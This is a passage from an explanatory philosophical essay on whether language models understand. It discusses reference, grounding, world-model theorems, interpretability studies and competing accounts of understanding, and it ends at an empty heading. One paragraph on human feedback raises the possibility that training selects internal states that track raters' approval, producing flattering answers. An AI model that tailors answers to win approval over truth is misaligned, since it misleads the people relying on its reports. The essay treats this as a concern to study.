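| Developers | They intend the model's words to have their usual meanings, as a thermometer's maker does with its readings | Another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
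| The user | They intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description | A randomly generated prompt could produce the same text |
| Readers | The text means what they could learn from it | If a frog croaked "rain" only before rain, its croak would count as a word |

The objection about developers isn't decisive. The same row of bumps could be decoration on one wall and braille on another, depending on why someone put it there, so it isn't absurd that identical models could differ in a similar way. Wheeler (2025) defends a view of this type in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, arguing that a model's names can refer because of what its designers intended, even though they are not links in human chains of reference.

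Koch suggests that a model could also introduce a name by giving a description. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits what the model wrote, and phrases like "the French monarchy" would get their reference from the training texts as usual. This works well for Robespierre, provided something makes the description count as introducing the name. In an ordinary chat, the user's request can do that. Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer if the prompt were random, but that judgement is much less certain.

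They suggest that if interpretationism is true, language models may well have intentions, and "Marion Starlight" can refer to Robespierre because the model meant it to. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing these to it explains its behaviour well, meaning that the resulting predictions are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to make. On this view, whether the name refers would depend on the model's patterns of behaviour, and so on an ability, whereas an etiology-based requirement makes it depend on history.

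### What images, tools and feedback add

Most chatbots are now trained with more than text prediction, so Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. The other kinds of training differ in what they contribute.

Images can connect a word with how a thing looks, and a few can be enough if the text has already supplied the structure. In the tram example, one photograph of Airport labeled with its name would cut the 8 possible matchings to 2, and a labeled photograph of Bridge would then leave only the right one. A photograph of Castle would not help choose between the 2, because Castle is opposite Airport on the loop. The photographs must be paired with names. Bender and Koller describe a model that trains on text and on photographs separately, with no connection between them, so it has no way to learn which photographs the word "dog" fits.

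Tools connect a system to the world while it is running. If a chatbot checks a live weather station, its answer depends on today's temperature without relying on a human writer. That connection belongs to what Chen and colleagues call the embedded system, and it ends when someone disconnects the tool. If developers instead run the programs a model writes during training and reward the model when they work, the behaviour of real programs helps shape the weights, so the connection lasts after training ends.

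Human feedback adds a kind of selection. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, in the sense that teleological theories require. Suppose raters prefer true answers about Napoleon, and training therefore strengthens an internal state that tracks where he was at different times. The state then has a history of being useful *because* it matches the facts. Lederman and Mahowald object that text from models without this feedback seems just as meaningful.

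Their objection is a reason not to treat feedback as necessary, but feedback can still strengthen the connection. Text prediction also selects for internal states, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it directly favours plausible continuations rather than true ones. Plausible continuations are usually true in an encyclopedia, but not on a conspiracy theorist's website. Raters can favour the truth in both cases. But they can also be mistaken, or prefer answers that flatter them, so a state that feedback selects may have the function of tracking approval. The wax strawberries and class 949 raise the same difficulty.

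### "It only predicts the next word"

People often use a model's training history to explain away its apparent understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two such arguments. In a *superfluity* argument, critics claim that the history fully explains the behaviour, so we need not suppose that the model understands. In an *exclusion* argument, they claim that the history makes understanding impossible.

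A superfluity argument succeeds only if accepting the explanation from training means rejecting the explanation from understanding, and the explanation from training is the better of the two.

Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that these arguments usually meet the first condition. We can explain someone's action by what their neurons did and also by what they believed, and most people see no conflict between the two explanations. The term "next-word prediction" also covers many tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem, and a model could learn to do it by learning some logic.

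They also question whether the training explanation is better than the hypothesis that the model understands what people believe and intend. The training explanation is simpler, but that favors it only if the two are otherwise equal. "It was trained to predict text" is true whatever the model writes, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will get wrong. The understanding hypothesis does predict success on other tasks about beliefs and intentions.

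They concede one case, in which a model describes a feeling. Its training on people's descriptions of feelings plausibly explains the description completely, and does compete with the explanation that the model feels something.

The sceptic's best answer is to extend that concession. Training history can weaken the evidence for understanding without competing with understanding as an explanation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a student and a model each have a 50% chance of understanding a topic, and that either would answer a textbook question correctly 95% of the time if they did. A student who didn't understand would get it right 10% of the time. A model that didn't understand but had trained on many similar answers would get it right 90% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability that each one understands is

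student: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%

model: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The answer is good evidence that the student understands but almost no evidence that the model does. This difference holds only for answers that a model could plausibly produce from its training texts without understanding. The less a problem resembles anything in those texts, the smaller the difference becomes.

An exclusion argument succeeds only if the missing history is necessary for understanding and the model lacks that history. Grzankowski and colleagues challenge both conditions. On the first, they argue that cognitive science is too undeveloped for us to say with confidence what is necessary for what, and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. On the second, they respond to the claim that models have no representation of a reader's mind. They argue that a system that learns to predict what people write,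 and then trains on feedback about what they prefer, could well come to represent their intentions.

The sceptic can answer that representing someone else's intention to communicate is different from having one. A detective can work out what a blackmailer means to say without meaning to say it himself. The sceptic can also question who bears the burden of proof, since we cannot know that a model's history is sufficient if we do not know which kind of history is necessary. Grzankowski and colleagues start from the principle that we should attribute a mind to whatever behaves as if it has one, unless we find a reason not to. That principle is harder to rely on for a system trained to write as people do.

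### Referring without understanding

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about every name, they have shown only that a model's words can refer to the right things. Luke refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a program that picks single words at random from a library can produce the word "Napoleon", and that word refers to Napoleon even though the program understands nothing.

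Inherited reference therefore supports only the weaker of the two claims about history, that history helps to fix what a model's understanding is about. If a model understands something about the man who lost at Waterloo, the chain back to him can explain why its understanding concerns him and not a man just like him on Twin Earth. But the chain is no evidence that the model understands him. We would need to know whether the model can describe how the battle might have gone if the Prussian army had arrived a day later, or whether it represents what the outcome depended on.

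## Whether reliable success requires an internal model

Being able to describe how Waterloo might have gone is different from having an internal representation of what the outcome depended on. But perhaps no system could answer a wide enough range of questions about what might have happened without representing what the answers depend on. Several theorems seem to support this. If it is true, model-based and ability-based accounts would agree about every sufficiently capable system, and the choice between them would matter only for narrower ones.

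### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which respond to a system so as to control some outcome. A hunter's brain, for example, adjusts the aim of a gun as a pheasant flies past. They counted a regulator as optimal if it made the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

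where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is low when the outcome is predictable.

The proof is short. Suppose that, in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. So an optimal regulator never varies its action within a state in a way that affects the outcome. Any remaining variation has no effect on the outcome, so removing it leaves a regulator that is still optimal and takes one fixed action in each state.

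In the theorem, "model" means only this assignment of actions to states. Conant and Ashby concede that a needlessly complicated regulator can be optimal without being a model. A worse problem is that the assignment can be just a table, or even the same action for every state. If a heater is jammed on and keeps a room at exactly 40°C, the temperature has zero entropy, and the heater's only action counts as a model of the room.

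Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the original Good Regulator paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematical paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model must make predictions that represent the target and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The jammed heater does not meet this requirement because it makes no predictions.

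### Recovering causes from choices

Two newer results use a much stronger notion of a model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an observer could infer about the world from the choices of an agent that copes well when its environment changes.

Suppose an agent predicts whether a seed will sprout, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A watered seed sprouts with probability 0.8, but an observer doesn't know this probability. The observer tells the agent that the seed was watered with probability q and otherwise boiled, which always kills it. The seed will then sprout with probability 0.8q, so the agent should predict sprouting only if 0.8q is more than 0.5. As the observer raises q, the agent's prediction changes at q = 0.625. The observer can then work out the unknown probability by dividing 0.5 by 0.625, which gives 0.8.

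The observer can do the same for seeds that someone has deliberately kept dry. If the prediction now changes at q = 0.833, dry seeds sprout with probability 0.6. The difference shows that watering helps seeds sprout. The observer couldn't infer this just from noticing that watered seeds sprout more often, because gardeners might water only the best seeds.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. If an agent chooses optimally under all such changes and mixtures of changes, its choices almost always determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score. If the agent falls short of the best expected score by up to δ, the observer can still recover an approximate model. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well after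 such changes.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, although it may be told what has changed. The best choice must depend on the environment, and the agent's choice must not affect the variables that determine its score. A doctor who only assesses patients' risks could meet this last condition, but treating the patients would violate it. Richens and Everitt expect the result could be extended to such cases.

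### Recovering probabilities from goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can observe all of them and can eventually reach any state from any other. Fixed probabilities determine which state follows each action. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomising.

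Take a gate that can be Down or Up. Pressing RAISE when the gate is Down lifts it with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it Down. Pressing LOWER always brings it Down. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press LOWER first, then try to raise the gate ten times and succeed at most k times
- press RAISE first, then try to raise the gate ten times and succeed more than k times

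The first press doesn't count as one of the ten attempts, and the agent lowers the gate after each success. Since the agent can't influence how often the gate rises, all it can do is pick the likelier option, and its first press shows which one it picked.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | RAISE |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | RAISE |
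| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | LOWER |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | LOWER |

The agent switches at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The exact match is partly luck, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at k = 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating the procedure for the other combinations of state and button gives a complete model of the gate.

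An imperfect agent gives a rougher estimate. If it is only guaranteed to achieve each goal at least half as often as the best possible agent, it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. More generally, let n be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and let δ be the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible one. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then for n greater than 1,

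|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the gate, P is 0.7, so the error is at most 0.046 if the agent is perfect and n is 201. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate but can handle goals with 20,001 steps, the error is at most 0.015. An agent that often fails may therefore still need an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent with n = 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability.

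Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With a goal length of 50, the procedure's average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training increased from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents already planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure couldn't access, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but doesn't show that agents built without one develop it.

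### Why one-step goals are not enough

Suppose the agent only receives goals for the next moment, such as "make the gate be Up next". From Down, it should press RAISE whether this works 70% of the time or 1%, because LOWER never works. Its choice shows which button is better but not how likely either is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such goals puts no limit on any particular transition probability.

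The longer goals avoid this limitation because the first press can show which of two bets the agent prefers, whereas with a one-step goal the first press is the whole attempt. The limitation applies only when estimates have to be inferred from choices. A network that predicts the next state by assigning a probability to each possibility, as language models do for tokens, outputs its estimates directly.

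The two theorems also differ in the kind of knowledge they require an agent to have. Imagine a machine with two dials that always move together. An agent that knows how likely each pair of readings is can plan for any goal without knowing which dial drives the other. It needs that causal knowledge only if someone might disconnect one of the dials. So coping with changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment, and "broad ability" is too vague to determine which model an agent must have.

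Three papers extend or limit the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that can't observe everything or that randomise, and shows that less general agents can also contain enough information to recover a model. By contrast, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that an agent optimised for a single reward needn't contain full information about its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent isn't reliably competent, its behaviour may fit a model that differs from the true one. Real agents tend to be competent at some things and not others, so an observer may be able to recover only parts of a model.

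### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that a world model is encoded in a broadly capable agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that every such agent has the internal structure a model-based account requires. It applies to any agent with the right policy, including one that, like Blockhead, looks up every action in a table.

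A table with 11 entries is enough for reliable success at the gate. It gives RAISE as the first press when k is 0 to 6 and LOWER when k is 7 to 10. The observer can recover the gate's chance of rising, 0.7, from this table, but no part of the table functions as a representation of it. If an agent stored this probability and planned with it, changing the stored value to 0.3 would make the agent switch to LOWER at k = 3 instead of k = 7. Getting the same result from the table would require changing four separate entries.

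Still, the same procedure works for every suitable agent and environment, so the number 0.7 must come from the agent rather than the observer. By contrast, when a voice recorder stored a passenger's tram journeys, all the information about the line's layout came from the person interpreting the recordings. The agent's choices contain the information in the recovered model, but this doesn't satisfy the further requirement that the agent exploit an internal representation of it.

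Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, go further and make the observer part of the definition of a model. The observer assigns each of an agent's internal states a set of possible environment states as the agent's "beliefs", which must change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information. Virgo et al. prove that an observer can attribute such beliefs to any agent that can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits.

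This applies even to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so it always "believes" that the door is in one of the states from which the door will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because the belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. But they hold that one system can have several valid interpretations, and that the observer chooses which to adopt.

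A defender of model-based accounts can reply, as with Blockhead, that a complete lookup table for very many long goals would be impossibly large. But this doesn't show that the agent has one unified model, because a patchwork of local rules, like the one Freeborn describes, can also be much smaller than a lookup table.

The theorems therefore narrow the gap between the two kinds of account but do not make them equivalent. Broad ability would guarantee understanding if a model-based account required only that a system contain enough information to reconstruct the target's structure. But if the account requires a representation that the system uses, researchers still have to examine the system's internals to check for one. A defender of an ability-based account can accept both theorems and say that they show how much a broad ability includes.

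### Same answers, different insides

Networks that reach the same answers by different methods are a more direct test of whether the accounts agree. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 59. Some used the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team called the Clock. Others, with a slightly different design, used a method the team called the Pizza. Both kinds of network got every sum right.

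The Pizza method also places numbers on circles, but it adds the positions of the two points instead of rotating one by the other. For numbers at angles A and B, the result is

(cos A + cos B, sin A + sin B) = 2 cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

This vector points halfway between the two numbers, and later steps double its angle to get A + B, but it is very short when the numbers are almost opposite each other. Its length is proportional to |cos((A − B)/2)|, which on a circle of seven numbers is 0.90 for 4 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3. On a second circle with steps twice as large, it is 0.90 for 0 and 3. The network can get every sum right by combining several circles.

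Researchers disagree about how different the two methods are. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that studying whole groups of units together shows that both designs implement the same algorithm. Even if they are wrong, a model-based account needn't treat the methods differently. Both networks represent the numbers in a circle and use the circle to add, which may be all the account requires.

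A 2025 study by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that reliable success requires an internal model. It compared two sets of networks that draw the same pictures by computing the colour of each point from its position. The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar's team produced the second set by using standard training to reproduce those images. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could alter the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening the mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to its parts.

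The two networks give the same output for every point in the picture, so no further input could distinguish them. If the relevant ability is drawing the skull, they must count as equals on an ability-based account. On a model-based account, the evolved network alone can count as representing the mouth as a part of the skull. A defender of the ability-based account might also include the ability to learn variations of the picture, which could well be easier for the evolved network. But that ability belongs to the network together with a training method, so S is no longer the network alone.

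### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa, who led the original study of the Manhattan taxi models, used further training in this way with other colleagues in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict new paths very accurately. They then used an *inductive bias probe* to find out what else it had learned. In this method, researchers train a network a little further on a few examples of a new task that depends on the supposed underlying structure, then check whether it extends those examples as that structure implies.

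The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Vafa's team used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The program found formulas that were quite unlike Newton's law and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

The study shows that highly accurate predictions can be poor evidence that a network has learned Newton's law or can work out forces from a few examples. This network had neither the law nor the ability, so the accounts don't clearly disagree about it. The study also isn't a counterexample to the theorems, because predicting familiar kinds of orbit is a narrow ability.

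*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply by Ziming Liu and colleagues, suggests that the result depends on how the network is built and trained. When they gave a transformer positions as continuous numbers and added noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. This makes sense, because a couple of positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough for a step-by-step calculation:

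next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

An orbiting body's acceleration comes from the force of gravity. Success at predicting orbits therefore doesn't determine which model a network has, even when the network has a good one.

Vafa's team also found evidence that networks trained on sequences tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. Such networks may still distinguish the states within a group. The taxi model trained on random walks also groups intersections this way, but Beckmann and colleagues found that the directions for even the most similar intersections were 48 degrees apart on average.

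### Choosing what to test

Freeborn describes arguments about whether networks generalise as a proxy for arguments about whether they understand. Chen and colleagues ask whether designing a test of generalisation already presupposes which structure matters. The orbit study did presuppose this, since it tested for forces on the grounds that Newton's law explains the orbits. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses might fail that test but still predict very well where a planet will be many orbits later.

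The theorems involve a similar choice, because the observer of the gate begins with a list of states and actions and can recover only probabilities that connect items on that list. If the gate sticks more often when its motor is hot, an observer who lists only Up and Down will never discover this from the agent's choices.

Using a theory of the target to choose test cases doesn't turn an ability-based account into a model-based one, because the theory doesn't describe the system's internal structure. A tester who knows that the strength of gravity affects falling objects can ask how far a stone would fall on the Moon without assuming anything about how the system will find the answer. But testers with different theories of the target may choose different cases, and so disagree about which failures matter.

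## How the three accounts judge the same cases

Chen and colleagues imagine scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded key features of anxiety from the system's internal activity. Dr A points to its excellent benchmark scores, and Dr E points to its training and interactions with the world. (Dr P asks whether the system has any experience of anxiety.) Whose evidence should take precedence depends on what "understands" means, and Chen and colleagues warn that scientists who don't make this explicit will talk past one another.

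Suppose the system recognises anxiety in 95% of new case notes. It represents worry, a racing heart and avoidance of crowds, but researchers find nothing inside it that connects them. Another AI model wrote every conversation in its training data. Dr A now says that the system understands anxiety, while Dr M and Dr E say that it doesn't. All three can accept these findings, so they disagree only about what "understands" means.

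Dr M and Dr A can check whether they disagree only about the word "understanding" by not using it for a while. Dr M may predict that the system will miss a patient who avoids crowds but reports no worry, and Dr A may predict that it won't. They can settle this factual disagreement by testing such cases. They might also dispute whether the decoded features affect the system's answers, or whether its training data included the benchmark questions. If they find nothing to disagree about without the word, more experiments won't settle their dispute.

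People who share an account can set different standards. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. A primary school teacher may credit the child with understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but the same answer wouldn't be enough in an astrophysics seminar. Similarly, two people who both judge understanding by test scores could disagree about Dr A's system because one wants help with a psychology essay and the other wants an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs.

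### Verdicts on nine cases

In this table, "Disputed" means that people who hold the same account disagree about the verdict. The last column shows only whether a system meets the added requirement about history.

| System and target | Model-based account | Ability-based account | Etiology-based requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP, a table of measured falls; falling objects | No. Nothing in it represents how distance depends on time. | Disputed. It scores 83% on one test but fails at any time missing from its table. | Met if someone measured real falls, but the connection is only to those falls. |
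| EQUATION, a formula; falling objects | Yes. It represents distance as growing with the square of time. | Yes, where air resistance is negligible. | Unknown. Nobody has specified where the program came from. |
| Blockhead, a list of sensible conversations; English | No. It stores conversations whole and represents nothing that they are about. | Disputed. It can reply sensibly for an hour, but many people find it absurd to call this understanding. | Met if English speakers wrote the list, but not if the strings arose by accident. |
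| Taxi model trained on random walks, ordinary rides; Manhattan's streets | Yes. It has an accurate map and uses it to choose turns. | Yes. About 99% of its turns are legal. | Disputed. It learned from routes on a street map, not from driving. |
| The same taxi model, rides with detours | Disputed. The map is intact, but the model loses track of its position. | Partly. It completes 63% of these rides. | Disputed, for the same reason as on ordinary rides. |
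| GPT-4o; the ABAB rhyme scheme | Unknown. The experiment looked only at its answers. | Disputed. It can define the scheme but broke it when writing a poem. | Probably met. Its training text almost certainly included rhymed poems. |
| A chance-made copy of a trained network; whatever the original understands | Disputed. Its structure is the same, but some defenders use history to decide what a structure represents. | Yes. It can do everything the original can. | Not met, though abstract targets such as addition may be an exception. |
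| A therapist that has met only Alex; her near-double, Alex B. | Disputed. Its model fits Alex B. equally well but may still be a model of Alex. | Yes. It could help her just as well today. | Not met. It has had no contact with her. |
| A student network trained on a teacher's outputs; handwritten 3s | Unknown. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar structure. | Yes. It recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. | Disputed. Its only connection to 3s ran through the teacher. |

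Nine of the 27 verdicts are disputed, so knowing which account someone holds often isn't enough to predict their verdict.

The two taxi rows concern the same network with the same weights. If understanding Manhattan is a lasting property of the network, it can't vanish when someone forces a detour. A defender of a model-based account can compare the network to a cab driver who falls asleep in a colleague's cab, wakes up and gives wrong directions. The driver knows the city but doesn't know where they are. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the driver can look at a street sign. The network receives only a start, a destination and a list of moves, so tracking its position is a large part of the only navigation it does. On an ability-based account, the difference between the rows isn't puzzling, since a system can be more reliable over one range of cases than over another.

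In the rhyming case, the prompt supplied a first line ending in "out", and GPT-4o ended the third line with "soft", yet it correctly answered that these words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann object that the understanding was not entirely illusory, because the model could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake. They add that we can't tell from its behaviour whether a mechanism suited to writing rhymes was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others. Finding out would fill in the "Unknown" in the table, but it would not settle the dispute among defenders of ability-based accounts, who already know what the model did and disagree about how many of these abilities understanding requires.

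Defenders of model-based accounts disagree about the chance-made network and Alex B. because their accounts need some way to determine what an internal structure represents. Some include an etiology-based requirement for this purpose. Williams, for instance, uses a language model's training history to decide which of several matching structures explains its success. On this kind of view, the chance-made network may represent nothing, and the therapist's model represents Alex but not Alex B. Anyone who considers only present structure and use will say that the network understands whatever the original does and that the therapist understands both women.

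### Understanding as compression

Hybrid accounts require both an internal structure and the ability to use it. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) compares students who have just crammed for a logic exam with their teacher. The students may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher hasn't memorised, but the teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. Wilkenfeld also recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a trivial line in the middle.

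On Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that the first person can generate more useful information about it from an accurate, shorter representation. The representation is the model-based part, and generating information from it is the ability-based part.

This definition strengthens the case against LOOK-UP and Blockhead. LOOK-UP needs a new entry for every new answer, while EQUATION gives unlimited answers from one short formula. Blockhead needs a separate entry for every conversation, which is probably one of the least compressed ways to produce English.

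The verdict on student networks also changes. A student is usually smaller than its teacher, and if it can generate the same information from a shorter description, it understands better than its teacher. Under an etiology-based requirement, if learning second-hand made any difference, it would count against the student.

Wilkenfeld intended the definition for people, but *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* extends it to AI systems. Wilkenfeld admits that someone could shorten a proof by noticing that certain symbols repeat, without understanding the proof any better, but replies that people would rarely find this useful. Extending the definition to AI systems creates a problem for this reply, because a computer can easily shorten a proof this way.

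*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a stenographer who rewrites Tycho Brahe's astronomical records in shorthand. This makes them much shorter but doesn't help anyone predict where Venus will be, because the shorthand exploits patterns in the notation. Kepler's laws also shorten the records, but they do help with prediction because they exploit patterns in the motion of the planets.

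A network can also exploit patterns that hold only in its training data, as Freeborn's image classifier does when it relies on backgrounds. Queloz and Beckmann's formula helps to show what goes wrong. They propose that a learner ultimately aims to find the model M that minimises

L(future data | M) + λ × L(M)

where L is the length of a description in bits and λ is the weight the learner gives to simplicity. But the learner has only past data. If an actor appeared only in positive film reviews, a rule about that actor's name shortens the description of those reviews, but it won't shorten the description of next year's reviews if the actor starts making bad films. Queloz and Beckmann therefore treat compression as a by-product of understanding, which for them consists in having a model of the target's structure.

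Wilkenfeld's definition also doesn't mention history, so the chance-made network satisfies it as well as the original does, and under it the therapist understands Alex and Alex B. equally well. The definition doesn't directly address whether a compressed representation produced a particular answer, which matters when a network contains several competing mechanisms.

### Sound circuitry, depth and hold

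In their other paper of September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition of understanding for language models that does address this. They call a set of features, connections and circuits *sound* for a task to the extent that:

- its states match the parts of the domain that matter to the task, approximately and not by accident
- its processing exploits this match
- it would give correct answers reliably, over a stated range of cases, if it were active and controlled the output.

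A model understands what it is doing in a particular case when the case correctly activates ("recruits") sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. The circuitry may differ from case to case, and a group of mechanisms can be sound together even if none would be good enough alone.

Queloz and Beckmann then separate the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its sound circuitry is, from its *hold*, meaning how reliably the model recruits that circuitry correctly and lets it control the output. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models each answer 60% of questions about drug interactions correctly. One has a mechanism that covers only 60% of the interactions but always controls the answer. The other has a mechanism that covers all of them but controls the answer only 60% of the time. If neither model ever gets a right answer in any other way, their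 scores are

shallow understanding, firm hold: 0.6 × 1 = 60%

deep understanding, weak hold: 1 × 0.6 = 60%

The difference affects how to improve the models, because the first has more to learn about drugs, while the second needs to make better use of what it has learned. Asking each question in several wordings might tell them apart, since the first model should keep missing the same interactions. But this wouldn't work if the second model's good mechanism failed to determine its answers to the same questions every time.

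Some experiments suggest that depth and hold are separable in real models. Queloz and Beckmann describe one in which language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable mechanisms could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. In another, researchers found that a reasoning model worked in a few kinds of step, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that its base model could already perform them. They trained a simple classifier to choose the next kind of step and steer the base model towards it, which closed most of the gap between the two models.

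This definition handles the taxi model well. The model's map is equally deep on both kinds of ride but has a weaker hold on its moves during detours. The definition also allows explaining the rhyme scheme to be judged separately from writing with it, though judging the writing still requires looking inside the model. LOOK-UP does better under this definition than under most model-based accounts. Its entries match real falls and it uses them to answer, so for the times in its table it arguably has very shallow understanding with a firm hold.

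Whether the chance-made network counts as understanding depends on what "not by accident" means. If it means that the target must have helped to produce the match, the network understands nothing, and the definition includes an etiology-based requirement. If it means only that the match is systematic enough to hold up in new cases, the network does understand. The same choice affects the verdict on Alex B., whose resemblance to the therapist's model is a coincidence. On either reading, the definition leaves out experience.

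Queloz and Beckmann also say openly that they are redesigning the concept for language models, so their definition can't show what people already meant by "understands". Someone who thinks a program could never understand anything will not change their mind because of this definition. The value of the redesign depends on whether people need such a concept.

### Whether anyone needs the concept

Many people who build or use AI systems would say that if the outputs are good, it doesn't matter whether we call the process understanding. Queloz and Beckmann quote two philosophers with related views. Philipp Koralus thinks competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, and Robert Brandom thinks that to understand mathematics is to master its moves.

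Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument:

1. People have to decide which of a model's outputs to trust.
2. Purely mathematical descriptions don't help, because a model multiplies matrices whether its diagnosis is brilliant or absurd.
3. Past scores help, but they leave open how the model will do on an unusual new case.
4. So people need to know whether the process behind an output has properties such as sensitivity to causes, robustness and coherence with the model's other answers.
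5. These are the properties that philosophers use to explain what understanding is.
6. So anyone who separates trustworthy from untrustworthy outputs is using the concept of understanding, whatever they call it.

The best reply accepts the fifth step and rejects the sixth. The notion of understanding that has come back is a checklist, and people can test for each item separately. Grouping the items under one word is useful if they tend to occur together, as they do in people. But Queloz and Beckmann themselves argue that language models often have some of the items without the others. Claude, for instance, can explain the school method of addition but adds in a different way. If they are right, "understands" is a misleading label for the checklist. *Six misconceptions about large language models* similarly recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform.

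One can also challenge the fourth step, because people can sometimes check an output without examining the process behind it. A mathematician can trust a computer-checked proof no matter what produced it, and a doctor who reads that a patient may have preeclampsia can test the patient's urine for protein.

Such checks aren't always available in time, and somebody still has to decide what goes on the checklist. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann argue that the concept of understanding arose to help with this kind of problem. We can rarely watch a surgeon or a pilot deal with every possible emergency, so we ask them to explain a principle or say what they would do if something changed. Good answers suggest that they have a mental model that will also work in emergencies. This persuasively explains why we care whether people understand, but it gives less support to applying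 the concept to machines, since a good explanation from a language model is weaker evidence of what else the model can do.

The reintroduction argument therefore shows that people need to check for some of the properties that philosophers associate with understanding, but not that they need a single concept for them. The choice between accounts still matters in practice because it affects what people check. Before using the taxi model in a city full of roadworks, someone who cares only about abilities would test it on many detours. Someone who also looked inside the model would learn that its position signal weakens on long rides, and could predict errors on routes that nobody had tested.

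### A tool, an object of study, a companion

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most useful account depends on what a system is for. If it is a tool, performance may matter most, which favours an ability-based account. People who study a chess program to learn its winning strategies want to know how it works internally, so they have reason to prefer a model-based account. If the system serves as a therapist, teacher or companion, its history and experience plausibly matter more.

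One system can serve several purposes. An AI therapist is partly a tool, and a clinical trial could measure how well it relieves anxiety. But Alex may also want it to understand *her*, and may care that it learned about her from their conversations.

Chen and colleagues mention the artificial empathy paradox, the finding that AI-generated empathy loses its perceived value once people recognise that it is artificial. Recognising this doesn't change the words, so people must value something about their source. That doesn't show that the source is part of understanding, since people also pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy without thinking that the copy shows a different scene.

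An argument from purposes can therefore give a good reason to ask about a system's history instead of its scores, but it can't establish that the answer is about understanding rather than something else people value.

### Five steps for one claim

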